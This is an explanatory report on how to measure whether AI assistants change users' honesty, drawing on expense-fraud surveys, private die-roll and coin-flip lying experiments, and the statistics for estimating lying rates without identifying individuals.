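# Measuring how AI assistants change users' honesty when individual acts cannot be seen

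## What it means for an assistant to change users' conduct

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language and increasingly carries out whole tasks. People use assistants to write claims, applications and tax returns, and only they can check much of what they write. This makes it hard to tell by watching individuals whether assistants make their users more or less honest. But dishonesty can still be detected in a group. If a thousand people roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number, about 167 should report a six. If 300 do, many have lied, though nobody can tell which ones. In this report, aggregate inference means estimating how common an act is in a group without determining who committed it.

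A saleswoman comes back from a trip and asks an assistant to write an expense claim for an $85 dinner with a client and to make an image of the receipt, because she lost the original. The dinner took place, but a colleague who ate at home can type the same request and get the same claim. The two conversations on the developer's servers are identical, and so are the two claims the employer receives.

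Both kinds of request occur. *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense Receipts* (2026), a survey by the expense software company Emburse, found that 19% of American employees admitted using AI to invent a purchase and 15% to inflate a real one. Another 6% had only replaced a lost receipt for a real purchase, so about one in seven of those who admitted faking a receipt were claiming a true expense.

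Detecting a fake receipt image is not enough to establish whether an expense claim is honest. OpenAI attaches metadata to its images that marks them as AI-made, and acts on policy violations when it discovers them, according to Fox Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts*. The metadata cannot show whether anyone ate the dinner. Employers' human reviewers are worse at spotting fakes, since most of the new ones are too convincing for them, according to Schneier on Security's *Faking Receipts with AI*. A card record would expose an invented purchase, but it would not show that the person across the table was a client. Client entertainment, personal meals and mileage are among the expenses that employees most often misrepresent, according to Perk's *1 in 5 employees regularly misrepresent expenses* (2026), a survey by another vendor.

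The dishonest step often comes after the chat has ended, when the user changes a figure and submits the form in another system. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Who's in Charge?*, where they searched 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Privacy restrictions confined them to single transcripts, so they could not identify users who acted on bad advice and never came back to mention it.

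Some developers cannot read the transcripts. Under the terms that OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes for eligible business customers, staff cannot read prompts or responses even when an automated system flags them, and receive only a signal giving the type of activity. Fraud examiners have long faced a similar problem. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' study of 2,402 investigated cases, acknowledges that the true prevalence of fraud "may never be fully measurable". The expense schemes in the study had typically run for 18 months before anyone noticed.

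### Compared with what?

Suppose that 60 in every 1,000 claims written with an assistant are false. If the same staff, filing by hand in the same month, would have sent in 60 false claims per 1,000 anyway, the assistant changed nothing. If they would have sent in 40, it added two percentage points, and if 80, it made them more honest. The assistant effect is this difference between a group's rate of an act with an assistant and the rate the same group would have had without it, or with another version of it:

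$$\text{assistant effect} = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}$$

The same people cannot file the same claims under both conditions, so nobody can observe the second term directly. Every method of measuring the effect must use a substitute for it. The baseline also depends on the decision being made. An employer deciding whether to allow assistants needs a comparison with no assistant, while a developer about to release a new model needs a comparison with the old one. The effect can be positive in one comparison and negative in the other.

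A rise in AI's share of fake receipts is easy to mistake for a rise in fraud. AppZen, a company whose software audits expenses, flagged no AI-made receipts in March 2025. By mid-May 2026 they made up 70.8% of the fakes it flagged, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026). Suppose there were 100 fakes per million receipts in 2025, all made from templates. If the forgers merely switched tools, 2026 might bring 29 template fakes and 71 AI-made ones, with no increase in fraud. If template fakes stayed at 100 and AI users added 242 more, fraud would more than triple, but the AI share would still be 71%.

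In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's co-founder says fakes are still an "extremely small percentage" of all receipts. That is some reason to doubt that fakes have risen sharply, but to decide between the two explanations, we would need to count fakes per million receipts in both years, using equally good detectors.

### Rates, habits and total harm

The most obvious measure is the share of acts done with AI that are dishonest, such as the share of assistant-drafted claims that are false. This share can be high even if nobody has become less honest, because people who would have cheated anyway may now use AI to do it.

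The change in users' conduct on tasks done without AI is a separate quantity. A worker who has padded a few claims with an assistant's help may begin to round up the hours on a handwritten timesheet. An assistant that keeps asking for the real figure might instead leave its user with a habit of care. Inspecting AI-assisted claims, however thoroughly, would not reveal either effect.

Total harm is something else again:

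$$\text{total harm} = \text{rate} \times \text{number of acts} \times \text{damage per act}$$

The number of acts here includes honest ones, and it matters because assistants make things easier to do. In Perk's survey, 42% of employees said they leave small legitimate expenses unclaimed, mainly because claiming is not worth the effort. If an assistant removes that effort, employees will file many more claims. The numbers in the table are invented, except for the losses per false claim, which follow AppZen's averages of $182 for a template fake and about $100 for an AI-made one.

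| Invented company | Claims filed | Share false | Loss per false claim | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 100,000 | 1% | $180 | $180,000 |
| With it, same rate | 300,000 | 1% | $100 | $300,000 |
| With it, lower rate | 300,000 | 0.8% | $100 | $240,000 |

In the middle row, the staff are as honest per claim as before and each lie costs less, yet the company loses two-thirds more. In the bottom row, the staff are more honest than before, but the company still loses more than it used to. Rare events in a popular product add up in the same way. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot that has 100 million daily conversations.

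Each factor needs a fixed unit. Expense fraud does about $100 of damage per AI-made receipt in AppZen's data, around $330 a year per regular offender in the United States by the estimates of Perk's respondents, and a median of $36,000 per scheme in the cases ACFE collected. These figures do not conflict, because they cover a receipt, a person's year, and a long-running scheme serious enough for a professional to investigate. Prevalence, the share of people, conversations or documents with a given property, also depends on the unit. One employee in AppZen's data submitted 45 fake receipts, so the share of receipts that are false can differ widely from the share of people who submit them.

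### Opportunity and inclination

An opportunity effect is an increase in misconduct that occurs because AI makes it easier, safer or more profitable, while people's willingness stays the same. For example, faking a receipt once took special paper and printers, and later some skill with images, but now takes a one-sentence request to an AI. Someone who was always willing to claim for a dinner that never happened, and lacked only the means, can now do it. An inclination effect is a change in willingness itself, so it would also show in tasks done without AI. An employer can undo an opportunity effect by closing the loophole, but an inclination effect would persist when the worker changed jobs.

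The two are easy to confuse even in a careful experiment. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they instead set a dial for a machine, on a scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% chose honesty. The researchers suggest that the dial makes cheating morally easier because people don't have to spell out what they want done. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, describes people as "more willing" to misbehave when they can delegate.

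That is fair in everyday speech, but it does not yet show an inclination effect in the sense used here, because the same people might go back to honest reporting as soon as the dial was gone. Finding out would require observing their conduct without the machine.

A group's rate can also move when no individual has changed in either way. If 5% of a product's 10,000 users file false claims, and 2,000 people then join, 20% of whom file them, the overall rate rises to 7.5% even though everyone is as honest as before. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, describe a slower version of this in a theoretical model. Selfish people exploit those who use an AI that can only cooperate, and the selfish people prosper and become more common over time. Ao and Wu distinguish this change in the make-up of the population from a "within-person erosion of moral preferences". Whether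 such a change counts as part of the assistant effect depends on the group being measured. If the assistant attracted the newcomers, it raised the rate of false claims among its users even though no user became less honest.

### What people do and what they say

Conduct is what a person does, such as submitting a false claim. It differs from a stated intention ("I would pad a claim if I were short of money") and a moral opinion ("padding is no great sin"), and each of the three can change without the others. Among American employees, for example, the temptation to cheat on expenses seems to have grown much more than the cheating. In the Emburse survey, 27% admitted passing off personal purchases as business expenses, 3 points more than in a 2024 survey, while 20% had considered it, up 11 points.

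Even the 27% figure is self-reported. People may conceal what they did or agree to a question they read in haste, and the wording matters a great deal. In Perk's survey, 40% of employees had submitted an AI-generated receipt at least once, but only 8% did so regularly. AppZen's count is tiny compared with these surveys, at 745 employees caught across 174 companies, or about four per company. Either the surveys exaggerate or the detectors miss nearly everything, and quite possibly both. People's intentions are no easier to establish. When participants in one of the experiments by Köbis and colleagues wrote free-form instructions to an agent, they classed 25% of their own instructions as requests to cheat, while outside raters classed 40% that way.

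### Estimates, errors and confounds

The 40% in the Emburse survey is an estimate, a figure computed from some people that stands in for the unknown figure among all of them. Another thousand respondents would have given a slightly different one. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance variation, and for a share $p$ among $n$ randomly chosen people it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

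or 1.5 percentage points. Going about two standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval, here 37% to 43%, which matches the margin of error that Emburse reports. A method that builds such intervals will capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 surveys.

The difference between two survey results is subject to the chance error in both. If we treat the 2024 and 2026 polls as random samples of about a thousand people each, the interval for the 3-point rise in admitted misconduct is roughly −1 to +7 points, so there may have been no real rise. The interval for the 11-point rise in temptation is about 8 to 14 points, which is well above zero.

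But a different polling firm ran each survey, on differently defined groups of workers, and the interval doesn't account for that. This is a confound, a difference between the groups, other than the supposed cause, that could produce the gap by itself. For example, Perk, which sells expense software, reports that 24% of employees who file by email or spreadsheet regularly misrepresent expenses, against 18% of those with a dedicated tool. The software may help, or companies without such a tool may also have finance departments that don't check expense claims.

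Random assignment is the best-known remedy for differences between the people being compared. Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 participants either to report for themselves or to instruct a machine, so the groups differed in carefulness and greed only by chance, and the standard error accounts for such differences. Sharma and colleagues had no random assignment when they saw worrying conversations become more common in user feedback during 2025. The rise came at about the time of new Claude models, but the kind of user who sends feedback may also have changed, and the researchers do not attribute the trend to any model.

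A large sample reduces only chance error. The same researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (interval 0.045% to 0.052%). They still think the figure is probably too low, because most of what users did later was not in the transcripts.

### Groups of real users

Aggregate inference estimates how common dishonesty is without identifying who was dishonest. An employer who learns that 8% of claims are false cannot use that figure to recover money from anyone or to clear anyone under suspicion. In exchange, people have less reason to hide the truth, because their answers cannot expose them, and they keep more privacy, because nobody has to read a conversation or open a file on a particular person. This is a good trade when the question is about a product, since the developer needs to know whether the assistant changes the rate of dishonesty, and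 names would add little to that.

A deployment-scale evaluation measures such effects across a product's real users during ordinary use, rather than in a recruited sample. Most current tests do not do this. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) scored ten models on 48,540 conversations for behaviour that might help or harm people, but one language model simulated the user and another did the scoring. This method can show how an assistant tends to behave, but not whether it changes users' conduct, because none of the users were human. The delegation experiments did involve real people, but they were recruited participants, and the stakes were only cents.

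An assistant's effects on its users can be measured in live use, at least for outcomes other than honesty. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. An AI agent made the chats it was eligible to handle much faster but did not improve customers' experience. Chats handled entirely by human workers also became modestly faster, and customers rated them higher. A test confined to the AI's own chats would have missed the change in the human workers' chats, just as an audit of AI-drafted claims would miss a change in how honestly users fill out timesheets by hand.

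Larger samples also make small effects detectable. Suppose an assistant raises the share of users who file a false claim from 5% to 5.5%. Among 100 million users, that would be 500,000 more people filing false claims. With 300 people in each of two groups, the 95% interval around the difference is about 3.5 points either way, too wide to detect the increase. With a million in each group, it is about 0.06 points either way.

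## Inferring the rate of lying from private coin flips and die rolls

Private coin flips and die rolls are the simplest tools for estimating how often a group lies, because they cost almost nothing and everybody knows the odds. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 such experiments, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. Researchers could use the same method, comparing reported results with the known odds, to test whether people who use an AI assistant lie more or less often than people who don't, so its accuracy and weaknesses matter for that comparison too.

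### The die-roll task

Most of these experiments copy a design that Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, tried on students in Zurich between 2004 and 2007. It took less than ten minutes, so they added it to the end of other experiments. Each student sat at a computer and read that the roll of a six-sided die would determine their extra payment for filling in a questionnaire. A roll of 1 to 5 paid that number of Swiss francs (then worth about $0.80 each), and a 6 paid nothing. The student rolled the die, remembered the number and typed it in.

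Several details made lying safe. The experimenters stayed out of the room. The instructions invited students to roll again as often as they liked to check that the die was fair, and every screen included a reminder that only the first roll counted. After a few more rolls, the number showing on the die was no longer evidence of the first roll. The extra rolls also made lying more comfortable, since a student who rolled a 2 and then a 5 could report the 5, which had really come up.

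Among the 389 students who took part in the basic version for the first time, the reports looked like this:

| Payoff reported (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone were honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Zurich students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

Nobody gains by falsely claiming to have won nothing, so the 6.4% who reported a payoff of zero had presumably rolled a 6 and reported it honestly. Honest people roll a 6 one time in six, which puts the honest share of the group at about 6 × 6.4%, or 39%. The full five francs were claimed by 35.0%, which is 18.3 percentage points more than chance predicts. People who always claim the maximum actually roll it one time in six, so Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi multiplied the excess by 6/5 and concluded that at most 22% of the students were full liars.

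The share of students who reported a 4 was 10.6 percentage points higher than honest reporting would produce, so some students lied but claimed one franc less than the maximum. The researchers call this partial lying and suspect that its purpose is to disguise the lie. When they paid 41 new participants to guess what others had reported, 61% did not expect any excess of fours, so a 4 would have looked honest to them. Modesty may also play a part. In a version without a die, 34 students chose a payment between zero and five francs, and five of them took less than the maximum even though they had nothing to lie about.

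Some partial liars may also have reported a later roll. If every student had reported the better of two rolls, 25.0% would have reported a 4 and 30.6% a 5, close to the actual shares. But only 2.8% would have reported a zero, so this can't fully explain the reports.

The pattern held in most of the variations the researchers tried. Tripling the payoffs made no clear difference. In another version, students took their winnings from an envelope of coins, sealed the rest in a second envelope and dropped it into a box at the door, so nobody could link even a report to a person. Their reports differed little from those of students who left the envelope on their desk. Abeler and colleagues found much the same across their 90 studies, where raising the possible gain from a few cents to $50 barely changed behaviour and participants on average gave up about three-quarters of what they could have made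 by lying.

In Zurich, 111 students happened to take part twice, and the share reporting a 4 or 5 rose from 52% the first time to 77% the second. A study that tested people before and after they began using an assistant, with no comparison group, could mistake this effect of experience for an effect of the assistant. Correcting for it by a fixed amount would not be safe either, because repetition was associated with *lower* reports in the pooled data of Abeler and colleagues.

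### From reports to a lying rate

The calculation is easiest with two outcomes, one that pays and one that doesn't. Let $P$ be the probability of the bad outcome, which is 1/2 for a coin that pays on heads and 5/6 for a die that pays only on a six. A person can end up reporting the good outcome in two ways. With probability $1-P$ they see it and say so. With probability $P$ they see the bad outcome, and then they lie with probability $\lambda$, the lying rate. The expected share of good reports is therefore

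$$q = (1-P) + \lambda P$$

If $R$ of $N$ people report the good outcome, $R/N$ is an estimate of $q$, and solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{R/N-(1-P)}{P}$$

Hugh-Jones (2019), in *True lies*, works the case of 100 people who flip a coin, 80 of whom report heads. About 50 of them really saw heads. The other 30 heads came from the 50 or so people who saw tails, so the lying rate is 30/50, or 60%:

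$$\hat\lambda = \frac{0.80-0.50}{0.50} = 0.60$$

About 30% of the group lied, but the share who would lie if they had a reason to is probably higher. Half the group had no reason to lie, and we can't tell which of them would have.

The standard error of $\hat\lambda$ is the standard error of $R/N$, divided by $P$. For 80 heads in 100 flips, that is 0.04/0.5, or 8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 76%.

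A six-outcome task does not give a single lying rate, because the rate depends on which outcomes count as good. For the Zurich reports, the rate is 22% if only the five-franc payoff counts as good, 43% if four and five francs do, and 61% if everything except zero does. All three are correct because they measure different things. Only 22% would claim the maximum whatever they rolled, but 61% of those who rolled the worst number claimed a better one.

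Die-roll reports also can't separate how often people lie from how much they exaggerate. Harmon (2021), in *Measuring Individual Dishonesty Using (Repeated) Probabilistic Lying Games*, imagines two people who earn more for higher numbers. One adds a point to every roll below six. The other reports a 6 after rolling a 1 and otherwise tells the truth. Over many rolls, their reports have the same distribution, with no ones and twice as many sixes as there should be, although the first person lies five times as often as the second. A researcher who wants to count lies should therefore use a coin, or a die with a single winning face and a yes-or-no question. Reports from a full die can instead give an unbiased estimate of the average exaggeration, which was about one franc in Zurich.

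### Lies told and the probability of lying

The formula assumes that the number of real heads equals its expected value. If one person in a group of three reports heads, the estimated rate of lying is −33%, which is impossible, and all three may still have seen tails and one of them lied.

Garbarino, Slonim and Villeval (2018), in *A Method to Estimate Mean Lying Rates and Their Full Distribution*, tried to fix this by considering every number of real heads that could have led to the reports. Suppose four people flip a coin and two report heads. The simple formula gives a lying rate of zero. But perhaps only one person saw heads, in which case one of the three who saw tails lied, or perhaps nobody did, in which case two of four lied. Garbarino and colleagues weight each possibility by its probability for a fair coin, after ruling out more real heads than reported ones because they assume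 that nobody lies to lose money. Here the weighted average is 17%. The method also gives the full distribution of possible lying rates, which they used to calculate confidence intervals, and they provided free software for the calculations.

Hugh-Jones tested those intervals on simulated experiments, where the true lying rate is known. The new 95% intervals contained that rate in only 71.0% of cases, while ordinary intervals based on the simple formula contained it in 94.4%.

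The method goes wrong when ten people flip a coin and all ten report heads. The chance of ten real heads is 1 in 1,024. In all other cases somebody saw tails, and everybody who saw tails lied, so the software estimates a lying rate of 100%, with an interval from 100% to 100%. But 1 in 1,024 is the right figure only if all ten are liars who would report heads whatever they flipped. If nobody is a liar, all ten heads are real. If exactly two are liars, the eight honest people must have seen heads, and the chance that both liars did too is 1 in 4. A large number of reported heads is evidence of both lying and luck, but the method's weights account only for the lying.

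There is a deeper disagreement about what to estimate. With $T$ real heads, Garbarino and colleagues estimate

$$\text{share of lies told} = \frac{R-T}{N-T}$$

The share of lies told is the fraction of people who lied among those who saw tails. The lying rate $\lambda$ is the probability that a person would lie on seeing tails, and it covers people who saw heads as well. If ten people report heads and nine of them did see heads, the share of lies told is 100%, but it is based on one person and we learn very little from it about the other nine. For a question about an assistant's users, $\lambda$ is the quantity that matters, because it does not depend on how the coins happened to land.

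Garbarino and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote Hugh-Jones's objection that their estimate can be too high in small samples with little lying. In their own simulations, the method also performed poorly in large samples with a lot of lying. With 100 people and a true lying rate of 50%, their 95% interval did not contain the true rate 25.2% of the time. They also found that their method detected lying more often than the usual test, which they counted as an advantage. Some of that gain comes from using a less strict threshold. By their figures, 58 heads in 100 flips are enough to exclude zero lying, but a completely honest group will get 58 or more heads about one time in fifteen.

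The choice of method can change how precise a published estimate appears. In one experiment, 57 of 98 people claimed the best outcome of a die roll. The researchers used the Garbarino method and estimated a lying rate of 49.7%, with an interval from 45.3% to 54.0%. Hugh-Jones's recalculation gives an interval from 38.0% to 61.1%, about two and a half times as wide.

For small samples he recommends a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a judgement of how plausible each value of $\lambda$ is and then updates it with the data. His example has 33 heads in 50 flips. If every lying rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, then afterwards the plausibility of each is proportional to the probability of getting 33 heads with it:

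$$\left(\frac{1+\lambda}{2}\right)^{33}\left(\frac{1-\lambda}{2}\right)^{17}$$

This expression peaks at $\lambda = 0.32$, the value the simple formula gives. At $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.6$ it is about one-fourteenth of its peak. The average of $\lambda$, weighted by plausibility, is about 0.31, and the shortest range that contains 95% of the total runs from about 0.06 to 0.55. So after 50 flips with two-thirds heads, the share of people who would lie could quite possibly be only one in fifteen, or it could be half.

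The drawback of this method is its starting judgement, which may differ between researchers. The judgement hardly matters with 500 people, and at that sample size all the methods in Hugh-Jones's simulations gave almost equally accurate point estimates. He considers the ordinary intervals safe from about 100 people upwards, but a study that size can still easily miss a low rate of lying. A coin-flip study of 100 people has an 80.6% chance of detecting a lying rate of 25% but only a 21.4% chance of detecting one of 10%.

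Studies that small also make the literature unreliable, because those that happen to find an effect are more likely to be published. Bartoš, in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, examined 286 test results from 99 articles and estimated that few would replicate and that many studies were missing from the published record. A striking effect of some treatment on cheating should not be given much weight if it comes from a single study of a hundred people.

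### The price of secrecy

Hiding the outcomes encourages people to behave as they would unobserved, but it costs information. The variance of the estimated lying rate shows how much. The variance of $R/N$ is $q(1-q)/N$, and dividing $R/N$ by $P$ divides its variance by $P^2$. The expected share of bad reports is $1-q = P(1-\lambda)$, because only honest people who saw the bad outcome report it. Substituting this gives

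$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\lambda) = \frac{q(1-q)}{NP^2} = \frac{q(1-\lambda)}{NP}$$

Now imagine that a hidden camera recorded every roll. About $NP$ people would see the bad outcome, the researcher could count the liars among them, and the variance would be $\lambda(1-\lambda)/(NP)$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{q}{\lambda}$$

For a fair coin and a lying rate of 0.30, $q$ is 0.65 and the ratio is about 2.2, so the private version needs about 2.2 times as many people for the same precision. At a lying rate of 0.01, the ratio is about 50. In a thousand flips, lying at that rate adds only five heads to the expected 500, while the count typically varies by about 16 from chance alone.

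The rate of lying is easier to estimate when the winning outcome is rarer, because fewer honest wins are mixed in with the false ones and more participants could gain by lying. The table shows the ratio and the standard error for 1,000 participants.

| Chance of an honest win | Ratio at λ = 0.30 | Standard error | Ratio at λ = 0.01 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2.2 | 3.0 points | 50 | 3.2 points |
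| 1 in 6 | 1.4 | 1.9 points | 17.5 | 1.4 points |
| 1 in 50 | 1.05 | 1.5 points | 3.0 | 0.5 points |

Comparing two groups takes even more participants. Suppose the lying rate is 30% without an assistant and 35% with one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a coin-flip experiment needs about 5,600 people in each group, and a die-roll experiment with one winning face needs about 2,200. If researchers could watch the coin flips, they would need about 2,700 in each group. These are large samples for a laboratory, though not for a product with millions of users.

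Letting a computer draw the outcome and keep a record removes the statistical noise, but when participants know about the record, it also reduces the lying that the researcher wants to measure. Abeler and colleagues found that people exaggerated significantly less when they knew someone could later compare the draw with their report.

### When the odds change the conduct

The table assumes that the lying rate stays the same as the odds of winning change, which may well be wrong because a claim to have won a 1-in-50 prize looks more suspicious than a claim to have flipped heads. Abeler and colleagues had people draw from an urn and report whether they had got the outcome that paid more. When they raised the probability of that outcome from 10% to 60%, the lying rate rose by almost 30 percentage points. They argue that people care about both being honest and being seen as honest, and that a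 false claim to have won looks less suspicious when winning is likely.

Schild, Moshagen and colleagues (2020), in *May the odds — or your personality — be in your favor*, tested the idea in three online studies with 5,297 people. In the first, 1,058 participants flipped a coin 15 times and won a bonus if they reported enough heads. The threshold varied across eight groups, but dishonesty did not differ statistically significantly between them. A larger study compared two thresholds. The estimated rate of dishonesty was 25% when an honest player had a 1.8% chance of winning and 53% when the chance was about 70%.

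Those results could also arise because a lower threshold makes the lie smaller, such as reporting five heads instead of four. So in the third study, people copied down one of several meaningless strings of letters, saw a string that the computer had picked at random, and said whether the two matched. No string was closer to a match than any other. With 50 possible strings, 20% of participants were dishonest, compared with 40% when there were two.

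Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalysed 16 earlier studies with about 5,000 responses and found only ambiguous evidence for such an effect. But most of those studies set the chance of an honest win at exactly 25%, and none set it above 50%, so an effect would have been hard to detect. The experiments that deliberately varied the odds deserve more weight.

If the lying rate falls as the prize gets rarer, a rare prize loses much of its statistical advantage. With 1,000 people and the lying rates from the letter-string study, the standard error is 2.9 points for the two-string version, where the rate is 40%, and 1.3 points for the 50-string version, where it is 20%. Both errors are about 7% of the rate, so an assistant that increased lying by a tenth in relative terms would be almost equally hard to detect with either version. The rare prize is still much better if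 the assistant adds the same number of percentage points whatever the odds, but nobody knows in advance which kind of increase to expect. At the least, both groups in a comparison need the same odds, and lying rates from coin and die tasks should not be compared as though they measured the same thing.

### Reports that break the assumptions

All the calculations so far assume that nobody who sees the good outcome reports the bad one. People might do so to avoid looking greedy, or by mistake. Checking this requires knowing the real rolls. In a study of informal milk markets in India, Markus Kröll and Devesh Rustagi used a die that secretly transmitted each roll by Bluetooth. Garbarino and colleagues report that participants understated their roll in 9 of 2,880 cases, or 0.3%. Abeler and colleagues saw no downward lies when the computer recorded the draws, but their participants knew about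 the record, so the secret die is the better evidence.

If a share $\delta$ of the winners deny having won, the estimated lying rate falls by $\delta(1-P)/P$. For a coin this equals $\delta$, so if 0.3% of winners deny having won, the estimate falls by 0.3 percentage points. That hardly matters when 30% of people lie, but if the true rate were 1%, the estimate would miss nearly a third of the lying.

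Careless answers can distort the estimate more, and their effect depends on the device. Someone who clicks "yes" or "no" at random in a coin task reports a win half the time, exactly as an honest person does. In a die task with a one-in-six chance of winning, random clicking produces an apparent lying rate of 40%, since (1/2 − 1/6)/(5/6) = 0.4. If 5% of an otherwise honest group answer this way, the group appears to have a lying rate of 2%. An assistant that only made its users less attentive would therefore seem to make them dishonest. Schild and colleagues asked participants afterwards what the odds had been and dropped those who got it wrong, about 4% in one study and 6% in another. In a comparison of two groups, however, this could remove different kinds of people from each.

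Chance devices aren't perfect either. For *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023), 48 people flipped coins 350,757 times, mostly in long sessions and on video. The coins landed on the side they had started from 50.8% of the time. A physical model had predicted about 51%, because a coin that wobbles in the air spends slightly longer with its original side up. Most people's rates were close to 50%, but one person's was 60.1% over 2,800 flips. The bias shrank as people flipped more. There was no bias toward heads or tails, with heads coming up 50.0% of the time.

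If every participant in a lying task started with heads up and won on heads, an entirely honest group would appear to lie at a rate of about 1.5%. With 1,000 people, the standard error is twice that size, so nobody would notice the excess. With 100,000, the standard error is 0.3 points, and the same result would look like firm proof of dishonesty. For important decisions, Bartoš advises keeping the starting side secret, according to the University of Amsterdam (2023). That doesn't work when the person flipping also stands to win, but the instructions can assign the starting side at random, which brings the chance of heads back to one half.

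Such errors affect comparisons between randomized groups much less. If people in both groups start with the coin heads up, both estimated lying rates are too high by nearly the same amount, and the difference between them shrinks by only about 1.5%. A true difference of 5 points would come out as 4.9. A slightly loaded die also has little effect on the comparison, provided that both groups use dice from the same box. Carelessness or modesty can still bias the comparison if the assistant changes them, because they would then differ between the groups.

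### Scores for individuals

Researchers often want to know more than a group's rate of lying, such as whether the people who lie in a die task are also the ones who start using a new assistant or cheat elsewhere. Answering that seems to require a score for each person, which a private coin flip can't provide with any confidence.

Harmon shows that such scores are still useful as noisy measurements. He applies the group formula to a single person who plays several rounds. Someone who reports eight heads in ten flips gets a score of 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. Over many repetitions, the score would average out to the person's true lying rate, even if each score came from a single flip and could only be 1 or −1. But one person's score cannot show whether that person lied. Of 1,000 people who never lie, about 55 will flip eight or more heads in ten, and their scores will be as high as those of habitual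 cheats.

The error comes partly from the luck of the coin flips and partly from chance variation in the person's lying, since someone who lies half the time on average may lie more or less often in these particular rounds. Secretly recording the flips would remove only the error from the coins. Under Harmon's assumptions, which include no downward lying, the combined error is unrelated to the person's true lying rate or to anything else in the analysis.

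What follows depends on which side of the question the score is on. If the researcher asks whether an assistant changes lying, the score is the outcome, and the errors average out. They widen the interval without pushing the estimate up or down. If the researcher asks whether liars behave differently in some other respect, the score is the predictor, and the errors dilute the relationship. An ordinary regression then recovers, on average, only this fraction of the true slope:

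$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true lying rates})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true lying rates}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

Suppose that people's lying rates average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the variance of the true rates is 0.09. With one coin flip per person, the error variance is 0.82, and the estimated regression slope is about a tenth of the true slope. With ten flips, the error variance drops to 0.082, and the estimated slope is about half the true one.

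Heck and colleagues dealt with the same problem in one-shot tasks by building the known odds of an honest win into the regression. Their 16 studies also measured Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. After the correction, the estimated probability of dishonesty was 38% for people one standard deviation below average on this trait and 15% for those one standard deviation above. Earlier analyses that ignored the chance noise had understated the link. The correction removes this bias but not the loss of precision, and Heck and colleagues calculate that detecting a small personality effect takes at least 3,200 people.

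When each person plays several rounds, Harmon suggests splitting the rounds into an early and a late half and computing a score from each. Luck in the early flips does not affect luck in the late ones, so what the two scores share reflects real differences between people, and their covariance estimates the variance of the true lying rates. The undiluted slope is the covariance of the other behaviour with one score, divided by the covariance of the two scores. This fails if early results affect later behaviour, for example if someone gets annoyed after five tails in a row and starts lying. To avoid this, Harmon proposes leaving out enough rounds in the middle for such moods to pass.

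## Experiments in which an AI receives, advises or makes the report

In the experiments described so far, people reported their coin flips and die rolls without help. In other experiments, a machine receives the report, gives advice beforehand or makes the report on the participant's behalf. An insurance customer may meet AI in all three roles, since a chatbot can take the claim, suggest what to write or fill in the whole form.

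### Reporting to a machine

Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, asked 468 students in Zurich to flip a coin ten times at home and report the results. Each winning flip paid two Swiss francs (about $2), so a student could earn up to 20 francs. The researchers randomly assigned the students to different ways of reporting. Some called the experimenter on Skype with the video off, and some typed their results to the experimenter in a chat. Others filled in a web form or called an automated line that played recordings of the experimenter's voice. All of them gave the same answers, "heads" or "tails" for each flip, and knew that nobody would ask follow-up questions. The estimated lying rates were:

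| | Spoken | Typed |
|---|---|---|
| To a person | 7.6% (call, 152 students) | 11.8% (chat, 86 students) |
| To a machine | 20.2% (recorded voice, 69 students) | 23.4% (web form, 161 students) |

Honesty depended on whether a person was there to receive the report. Speaking rather than typing made no significant difference, and neither did giving the machine a human voice.

The researchers' headline figure, that people cheat about three times more with a machine, comes from comparing the call with the web form. Callers claimed to have won just under 54% of their flips, and form users about 62%. For a fair coin, the lying rate is twice the share of reported wins, minus one, which gives 7.6% and 23.4%. *Cohn* (2022), the University of Michigan School of Information's summary of an article that Alain Cohn wrote for business readers, gives a smaller difference in lying rates, 9% against 22%.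 It combines the call with the chat and the form with the recorded voice, which makes the shares of reported wins about 54.5% and 61.2%.

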